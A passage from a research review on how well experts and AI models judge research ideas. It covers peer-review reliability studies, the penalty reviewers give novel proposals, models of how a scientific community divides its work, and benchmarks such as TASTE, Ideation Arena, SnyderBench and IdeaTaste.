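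Credit tends to go to scientists who already have it, which sociologists call the "Matthew effect". A well-known scientist may get more citations for the same paper, and also has the money and students to attempt risky work and survive a failure. Risk-taking among prize winners could therefore be a result of their reputation as much as a cause of it.

Another weakness of Uzzi's measure is that a conventional reference list may reflect how scientists presented an idea rather than how they came to pursue it. Authors finish the list after they know their results, and they may choose references to make a strange idea look familiar. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry instead of the calculus that had helped him find them.

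A study that tries to separate judgment from luck and reputation needs judgments recorded before the outcome, preferably several of the same work, and peer review provides these.

### How well reviewers foresee a project's value

Panels of scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and each application gets a percentile rank, with 0 the best. In 2015 two economists compared these ranks with the later output of 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution, they found that a rank about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% of their year. This suggests that reviewers see something in a proposal that the applicant's CV doesn't show.

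Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants ranked in the top 20%, since the agency now seldom funds lower-ranked ones. Among these, rank explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with above-median citations had a better rank than one with below-median citations 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the grants with a perfect rank of 0, 17% produced no citations at all.

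The two analyses are consistent. In the reanalysis, each percentile point corresponded to about 10 citations on average, so a ten-point difference is substantial for an agency that funds thousands of grants. But citations vary so much from grant to grant that the same difference is a poor predictor of which of two good proposals will do better. Most tests of research taste in AI ask for that kind of comparison.

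Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they leave out what may be the reviewers' most useful skill, rejecting bad proposals. (The reanalysis also could not adjust for the year of the award, and citation habits changed a great deal over the period.)

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had run the experiment, compared review scores with seven years of citations. They reported no correlation among the 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers are good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones.

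The NIH figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 among well-ranked grants, which is within the margin of error of the NeurIPS result. So sample size partly explains why some studies conclude that reviewers can predict success and others conclude that they cannot. In both settings, once the weak work is removed, expert judgments predict influence only slightly.

Cortes and Lawrence found two better predictors of citations on the same review form. Answers to a separate question about a paper's potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also makes papers easier to cite. If so, a model that learns to predict citations may partly be learning to recognise clear writing.

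### How far reviewers agree

In 2014 the two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 37.5%. Half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with 35% expected by chance, and about half of the accepted papers would again have been different with a different committee.

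The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. Of the committees' decisions, this one most resembles picking out the best research idea.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the same quantity without duplicating any reviews, using the public scores of 36,113 submissions to another large conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025. It estimates that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. The true figure may be higher, because the method somewhat understated the disagreement when Huang tested it on the 2021 experiment. The paper found no robust trend in disagreement over the nine years, even though submissions rose 24-fold.

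Authors are no more consistent than reviewers. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. The median author also gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance, although about a quarter of papers were accepted.

Studies of grant review usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. In the most cited study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They estimated reliability at zero and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. But all 25 applications had won funding in reality, some after revision, and reviewers look less reliable when every application is good because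 there is little real difference to detect. Across the full range of NIH applications, the combined score of a typical set of reviewers has a reliability above 0.6.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, give a better idea of ordinary conditions. They collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and registered their predictions in advance. A single reviewer's score had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviewers helps, according to a standard formula that assumes their errors are independent:

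reliability of k reviewers = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one reviewer. With r at 0.25, three reviewers reach 0.5 and nine reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it, and on average they used about three to five.

Replacing the worst reviewers would hardly reduce disagreement, because stable differences between reviewers, such as a habit of being out of line with the others, accounted for only 3% of the variation in it. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that hand-picked specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed more, by about 15% of the average level. Specialists may notice merits and faults that others miss, so their judgment isn't necessarily worse, but hiring more expert judges is not a simple way to make labels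 less noisy.

Discussion made NIH grant reviewers agree more within their own panel, but not across panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before their panels met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Labels from a single panel that discussed every item would therefore look reliable, but might match another panel's no better than chance.

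*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found very high agreement on applications to a European fellowship programme, even before reviewers discussed them. Reviewers also tend to agree more about weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for poor applications and 33–35% for the best. Some of that gap is an artefact of the scoring. Failing scores covered a much wider range than passing scores, so two reviewers could give very different scores and both still reject an application.

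### The penalty for novelty

Adding reviewers averages out their random disagreements but not a bias they share. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested for such a bias in 2016, using a real competition for research funding at a medical school. They randomly assigned 142 scientists to score 15 proposals each, and measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the literature. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Because the assignment was random, differences in reviewers' harshness cannot explain these results. The study did not follow the proposals to see how they turned out, so it cannot rule out that the novel ones were worse.

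The way funders combine scores can add to the penalty. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies usually fund by the average score and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If three reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 3 and another 7, 7 and 8, the second wins on average, although two of the three rated the first higher. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the funder wants. If one great success is worth many modest ones, as in Weitzman's search problem, the reviewers' disagreement is a reason to look again at the first proposal, but a funder who sees only the average will miss it.

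### Forecasting the results of experiments

Experts are better at predicting what an experiment will find. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them (62%) replicated. Beforehand, other researchers had bet on the results in a prediction market, and its prices implied that 63% would replicate. The prices also predicted well which ones would fail. Across several such projects covering 103 studies, market prices predicted the right outcome 73% of the time.

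Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics in 2018 to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was close to the truth and beat 96% of the individual forecasters. Academic rank and citations did not predict who would forecast well. The academics predicted the size of the effects more accurately than students and other non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. This is discouraging for experimental taste, because choosing which experiment to run mostly means ranking options.

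These forecasts are easier than real research decisions in one respect, because forecasters did not have to decide whether a question was interesting. Other researchers had already designed the experiments and, in Camerer's project, reported a positive result, so forecasters could look for warning signs such as a small sample. Still, the results suggest that experts' judgment is not equally trustworthy in experimental taste and problem selection, and there is a psychological theory of why.

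### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose snap decisions were often right. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein added that confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is right, because people feel equally sure of their intuitions in regular and irregular environments.

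Research fields differ in the same way, and so do decisions within one field. Someone who trains small language models may see the results of hundreds of experiments a year, often within a day, and can learn which changes tend to help. Those lessons may not hold at a different scale, as Anthropic found with its best weak-to-strong method. A mathematician finds out whether a proof is correct but gets much less feedback on whether the theorem was worth proving. In drug development, feedback can take a decade, and a drug may fail for reasons unrelated to the original idea.

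Problem selection meets the second condition poorly in nearly every field. A researcher chooses perhaps a few dozen problems in a career, waits years to learn how important each was, and never learns what the rejected ones would have yielded. Most reviewers get even less feedback because they never learn what happened to the proposals they scored, so it is unsurprising that they disagree even when they are senior.

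Alignment research contains both extremes. Researchers who look for planted flaws in a model can check each conclusion and improve with practice, but those who judge which line of work will make much more capable systems safe have had no such systems to learn from. Experienced alignment researchers' intuitions are probably much more reliable on the first kind of question than on the second, even when the same person is equally confident about both.

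### Why a community gains when its members choose differently

Disagreement among scientists can be an advantage for their community, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990. Suppose six laboratories want to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can work. Everyone agrees that approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 30% chance. Each laboratory using the right approach has a 50% chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

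If each laboratory simply picks the more promising approach, all six choose A. The chance that someone succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or 69%. If two of them work on B instead, the chance is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5⁴) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5²) = 88%

The sixth laboratory on A adds almost nothing to the chance of success, while the first on B could succeed even if A is unworkable. The split also protects against an overestimate of A's chance. If the true chance is only 50%, putting all six laboratories on A succeeds 49% of the time, while the 4–2 split succeeds 84% of the time.

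So it can be right for somebody to pursue a project even if every expert correctly ranks it second. Kitcher's more surprising point was that scientists' ambition can divide them between projects without a planner. Suppose successful laboratories share the credit equally. When all six are on A, each can expect 0.115 of the credit. A laboratory that moves to B can expect 0.15, so one moves. A second would get less by moving than by staying, so the community settles with five laboratories on A and one on B, which gives an 83% chance of success. Selfish choice therefore comes close to the best division but doesn't reach it.

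The example assumes, as Kitcher's model does, that everyone knows the odds and how many others are working on each approach. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon dropped that assumption in 2009. They simulated scientists exploring a landscape where each place is a research approach and its height is that approach's significance. "Followers" copied successful approaches nearby, while "mavericks" avoided what others had tried. Mavericks found far more, and adding a few to a population of followers helped. In 2015 Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson showed that some of these conclusions resulted from errors in the work, and that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best strategy. Learning from others may also not help much on a more rugged landscape.

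In 2010 Kevin Zollman studied a different danger, that a community gives up on a good idea too early. In his model, scientists choose between two methods and see their own and their neighbours' results. If early trials of the better method happen to go badly and everyone hears about it, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often. Stubborn scientists could have the same benefit, though a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected did badly. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that fewer connections help only on hard problems, where the methods are nearly equal or data are scarce, and that more communication is better on easier ones.

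Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions in which they controlled who could see whose solutions. Groups with less efficient communication consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted another person's solution only when it improved on their own, which makes early copying especially tempting, so the result may not apply to scientists who can see reasons to persist with an approach that isn't working yet.

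The models differ on how much variety a community needs and how to get it. The arithmetic of the six laboratories holds despite the criticism, because it assumes only diminishing returns and uncertainty about which approach will work.

### Human judgment as a yardstick

Noisy labels limit the score that any judge can get. Suppose an examiner labels random pairs of proposals by their review scores, and the model under test knows perfectly what an unlimited number of reviewers would think on average. If scores follow a bell curve and reviewers' errors are independent, then

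pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√reliability) ÷ π

With one reviewer per proposal and a reliability of 0.25, a perfect model would match the labels 67% of the time. That rises to 75% with three reviewers and 83% with nine. A second, equally noisy human reviewer would match the single-reviewer labels only 58% of the time. An accuracy of 60% could therefore be close to the limit or far below it, depending on how many reviewers scored each proposal. Examiners can raise the limit by using only pairs with a wide gap in scores, but this removes the close decisions, where taste matters most.

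A model that reaches the limit has learned what reviewers agree on, including any shared dislike of novelty. Adding reviewers would only make that dislike easier to learn. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would agree perfectly but both be wrong. Labels for alignment research, where experts also disagree, need an outside check for shared biases, such as later results for at least a sample of the proposals that reviewers scored low.

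Replacing many noisy judges with one consistent model also has a drawback, because it removes the variation among their judgments. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a review process makes errors, it may be better for them to vary, so that no type of paper loses every time. An author whom one committee rejects can try another. If every laboratory asks the same model which approach is best, all six choose A, and the chance of success falls from 88% to 69% even though the model's advice was correct. Agents whose proposals already resemble one another would make this worse. A test that scores one choice at a time cannot detect the problem, so a test of problem selection should also score the whole set of projects that a model would fund.

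Studies of human scientists give the most support to using experts to screen out weak proposals and to averaging groups of experts' forecasts of the results of defined experiments. They give much less support to treating one panel's ranking of good ideas as correct.

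## Tests against the preferences of alignment researchers

Noisy labels are a problem for any test of research taste, and Baig and colleagues put much of their effort into reducing the noise in their benchmark, TASTE. The figures given earlier, 60% for the best model and 77% for human researchers, come from TASTE, and their meaning depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the proposals and labels.

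### From 93 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from each proposal to questions that might have motivated it. One was what research could anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test never thought of. They discarded questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

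The same model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, for a total of 135. The selection favored proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved the quality of the proposals but made them less novel.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then judged the proposals. For each question, four researchers read the three proposals and scored each from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, six for the individual rating and four for the discussion.

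A pair of proposals qualified for the benchmark if one researcher, after discussion, had strong confidence about both and scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. The proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

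### How far the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues checked each preference against the scores of the two researchers who had rated the same proposals but discussed them separately. This is stricter than measuring agreement between discussion partners, which can be high even when another panel would disagree, as in NIH grant review.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Comparisons | Agreement with the other pair |
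|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, two-point gap | 18 | 83% |

The initial agreement of 53% is close to a coin toss, in line with the low agreement in peer review. Baig and colleagues say discussion and confidence ratings together raised agreement to 68%, but discussion alone did not help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Among strong-confidence preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with so few comparisons each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

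Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to study why the researchers disagreed. They had a model sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In 5%, it was unclear how the proposal fit the question, and the rest had other causes.

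About a third of the disagreements thus came from misunderstandings or gaps in knowledge, which a short conversation can fix. Disagreements that come from different expectations and priorities are harder to resolve. Baig and colleagues recommend that future tests keep researchers to their narrower areas of expertise. This may not raise agreement, because specialists reviewing Norwegian grant applications disagreed more than general panel members did.

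### What the filters do to the human figure

For many of the 92 pairs, no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outside researcher's score at random for each proposal and compared the two. Leaving out ties, the comparison matched the label in 77% of 85 pairs. They also give a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals.

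These are unusually easy choices. The researchers' scores after discussion yielded about 8,500 comparisons between proposals for different questions, and only 135 of them (under 2%) had both strong confidence and a two-point gap. About 90% had weak or medium confidence, and on those the outside researchers agreed about half the time. The 77% is therefore an estimate of how often experts agree when one of them is sure and sees a large difference.

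A model that reached 77% would have matched researchers only on clear cases, and TASTE could not measure how good its judgment was on close ones. Filtering is still reasonable, because a test needs questions that have answers.

Human accuracy also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues removed to enforce the cap. When they removed pairs at random instead, it ranged from 70% to 82%. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and human accuracy on the other 52 is about 70%.

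Even on these pairs, a model could score above 77%, since one that predicts the average opinion of many researchers might do better than any one of them.

### What 92 pairs can show about models

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%, while two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51% and 48%. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

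For a model that guesses on 92 independent pairs, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 5.2 percentage points

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range and every other model is inside it. A single guesser would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, but with 19 independent guessers, there would be about an even chance that at least one scored that high. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share proposals, so misjudging one proposal can make a model get up to ten answers wrong.

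The evidence that Fable 5 trails the researchers is somewhat stronger, with a gap of 17 points and a margin of error of about 13. But on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and people scored about 70%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Opus 5 scored 51% when Baig and colleagues asked it to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when they asked for its own opinion. Its score fell to 35% when they replaced the researchers' scoring guide with examples of past judgments. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both the guide and the examples. With this many variations and so few pairs, a few scores in the sixties would likely occur by chance, so the ranking of models on TASTE means little.

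The newest model that Baig and colleagues scored is Opus 5, from July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. More recent evidence on judgment comes from METR's November tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

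### Where the models go wrong

The scoring guide told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did this well enough. Models had the same guide but often did not follow this instruction. When two proposals answered the same question, fit with the question was the main reason in 42% of the models' written justifications, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it got 69% of the different-question pairs right but only 31% of the same-question pairs.

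Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points across five leading models. Fable 5 rose to 47%, which is still no better than guessing. With only 18 such pairs, these figures are rough. If the weakness is real, it matters because a researcher who has settled on a question often has to choose between several ways of answering it.

Many models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals. Reversing the order changed Fable 5's probabilities by an average of only 4 points, but the average change for other models was as high as 25 points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for whichever proposal comes first. Even so, the models most sensitive to order tended to score lower.

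In another experiment, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. A model's preferences correlated strongly with its own importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings barely predicted the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Novelty ratings predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own (−0.22 to 0.12). The models could therefore identify a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight.

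The alignment researchers preferred novel proposals, whereas Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers of medical research proposals preferred less novel ones. One possible reason is that the selection process had already made the alignment proposals resemble existing work, so an unusual one stood out.

### Agreement without results

TASTE compares opinions about proposals that nobody has carried out. If a model disagrees with the researchers, the test counts it as wrong, even if its preferred project would have produced the better result. When researchers disagree because their predictions conflict, at least one of them is mistaken, and only an experiment could show who. Ratings of research ideas can also change after someone has done the work. TASTE is therefore best understood as testing whether a model could replace a researcher's feedback on a proposal, which is one of the uses Baig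 and colleagues intend.

That feedback may not reliably separate strong proposals from weak ones. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the fellowship's first selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. In a separate comparison, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. But they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so this result doesn't show that the AI-written and human proposals were equally good.

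### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Some alignment questions depend on argument more than on experiments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test judgment on such questions in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They reason that people who cannot agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. Their dataset contains short texts that defend positions on topics such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, along with critiques of those texts. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central the issue it attacks is to the position and how successful the attack is, and then give it an overall score.

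One text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

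Cooper and colleagues measured agreement on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different standards for how detailed a critique should be, and only three remained after the raters discussed the critiques for seven to eight hours. On a measure that combines the separate ratings, the raters' first scores were between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the group's final average, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

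This is much better agreement than researchers reached on TASTE. The raters had about twice as long to discuss each item, and several of them had built the dataset together, so they may have shared more assumptions. The task is also narrower. Most of what a rater needs is on the page, while the value of a research proposal depends on experimental results and on future AI systems.

The dataset shares a weakness with TASTE, in that one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. Models might also score well by recognising style, since the team's own long critiques are almost always strong and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak.

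An enlarged version, with 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, makes up 60% of the index presented in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Redwood Research and Anthropic. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's score on this part is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

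Another 20% of the index measures consistency. A model fails one of these checks if, for example, it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, on which random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so further progress on the index will have to come from judging arguments and from consistency. Consistency is a weaker sign of good judgment, since a model can hold consistent beliefs that are all wrong.

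Opus 5 leads this index but scored 51% on TASTE. Skill at judging arguments may not carry over to judging research proposals, or TASTE may be too small to detect that it does. Opus 5 scored differently under two wordings of the TASTE prompt, which makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

### A larger test in computer science

TASTE is small, but tests that use expert preferences can be larger. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer science researchers. They gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of the works that a published paper had cited and asked for a new method. An expert in the field then compared two of the resulting proposals. To judge overall quality, the expert chose the idea they would rather spend time and resources developing.

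The best of 14 AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts' choices on overall quality 72.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for guessing. Most judges scored in the low to middle 60s. They did worst on feasibility, where the best score was 64.6%. The judges were all older models, such as GPT-5.1 and the Claude 4.5 family, yet most scored higher than the newer models did on TASTE.

Differences between the proposals probably explain much of this. Ideation Arena includes proposals from 24 systems of very different quality. Their ratings imply that the best system would beat the worst in about 97% of comparisons, and the weakest systems often produced brief outlines without technical detail. All the proposals in TASTE come from one model and one process, which polished them into the same format. Both models and human reviewers find it easier to recognise a thin proposal than to choose between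 two competent ones.

Chen and colleagues report that two experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 72.6% score of the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro. If 68.4% of experts preferred the same proposal in every pair, two experts chosen at random would agree 0.684² + 0.316² = 56.8% of the time, and a judge that always picked the majority's favorite would match a single expert 68.4% of the time. No judge can do better than that at this level of agreement. The 56.8% and 72.6% figures may cover different pairs or count ties differently. A second measure of agreement in the study, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is about 0.6, which suggests that the experts agreed more than 56.8% implies.

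When comparing proposals from systems of similar strength, experts chose the longer one 55.8% of the time on overall quality, and AI judges did so 58.9% of the time. A model trained on these preferences could therefore score slightly higher by writing longer proposals.

Proposing good ideas and recognising them also appear to be different skills. GPT-5.1 ranked first of the 24 systems at writing proposals but ninth of the 14 judges at judging overall quality. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, ranked tenth at writing proposals. A test that only asks models to choose between proposals is therefore a poor guide to how well they write their own.

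### Better study designs, but not better questions

The experts in Ideation Arena also rated the importance of a proposal's problem separately from the feasibility of its method, but systems' scores on the two had a correlation above 0.95. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a clear difference between questions and designs using a test called SnyderBench. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, one of Hall's advisers, as examples of good taste. The models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

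The judges were AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics. They compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its research question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4's designs beat those of Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than the papers. Both human and AI judges have rated almost all of the two companies' leading models since January 2026 above the papers. Older models typically proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Newer models look for natural experiments, where chance or a rule creates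 comparable groups.

However, the comparison may make the models look better than they are. Snyder had to work with data that existed, while the models can propose cleaner natural experiments than anyone would find in practice. Some of his papers are also decades old, and the models may have learned from methods developed since.

Most of the newer models still did substantially worse than Snyder on the importance of their questions. But the human judges did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it. The judging was blind, which counts against this explanation unless the style of the proposals revealed whether a human or a model wrote them.

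If the verdicts on the questions were pure noise, the models would win about half of the comparisons. They won clearly fewer, so the verdicts must reflect some shared preference, which may come mainly from the AI judges. If it does, the result is weak evidence about which questions in politics matter, and better evidence that models can recognise an established scholar's questions but can't produce equally good ones.

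## Tests against what researchers went on to publish

Expert panels are small and expensive, and their members often disagree. The published literature is a much larger record of researchers' choices, and several groups have used it to build tests that share a basic design. They pick a date, give a model only the literature from before that date, and ask it to propose research or predict which work will do well. They then compare its answers with what researchers published afterwards. For example, if a model proposes a method in January and a laboratory publishes that method in June, the proposal counts as a match.

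### Comparing proposals with eight months of papers

Zhong and colleagues built IdeaTaste from four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. For each area, they assembled a library of 30,000 to 95,000 papers dated up to the end of 2025. They used another 11,566 papers, from January to August 2026, as a record of what researchers did next. Agents running on six language models searched the library and wrote one proposal each, usually in groups of 300. The study covered more than 90,000 proposals.

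Citation matching compares reference lists. For a proposal and a paper, it is the number of references they share divided by the number of different references in the two lists together. If a proposal cites 10 works, a paper cites 20 and they share 5, the score is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. Each proposal keeps its score with the closest paper, and each paper keeps its score with the closest proposal. With P as the average over proposals and H as the average over papers,

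citation matching = 2 × P × H ÷ (P + H)

Suppose all 300 proposals are about one popular topic. Each may have a close paper, so P is 0.20, but most papers have no close proposal, so H is 0.02. The plain average would be 0.11, while the formula gives 0.036. A group of agents therefore has to cover the whole area to score well.

For idea matching, a language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and checks whether any of them matches the paper under each heading. Rarer matches count for more, so each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper under that heading. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with a similar paper and 4% share an approach, so the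 weights are 1.8 and 4.6. A paper counts as about 25% covered if its problem and motivation appear among the proposals, and a matching approach would add another 40 percentage points.

Human papers also differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other and called the result the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. No group of agents reached half the human level on either measure in any area.

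Some of this gap probably comes from the agents' lack of recent information rather than from worse taste. Unlike the agents, researchers writing in August 2026 and the colleagues whose papers set the human level could respond to models and papers that had appeared since January.

The results are also weak evidence about the best current models. Most of the six models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none was a leading model when the study appeared in November 2026.

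### Shared problems, different approaches

Agents named the same problems as human researchers much more often than the same approaches. When each agent had an assigned topic, those running on Llama 4 Scout matched the problem of 10% of the papers in machine learning systems, but the approach of fewer than 1%. Human papers show a similar drop, because an approach is more specific than a problem. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level in every category. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind on approaches, reaching 6% of the human level on problems but under 3% on approaches.

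Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a problem into a concrete approach. Their breakdown by heading covers only these two models and clearly supports the conclusion for one of them.

One of their examples concerns language models made of many sub-networks, called experts, which take time to load from slow memory. A 2026 paper retrained the component that picks the experts so that it reuses recent ones. An AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts to load early. That might work just as well, but it counts as not matching the paper's approach.

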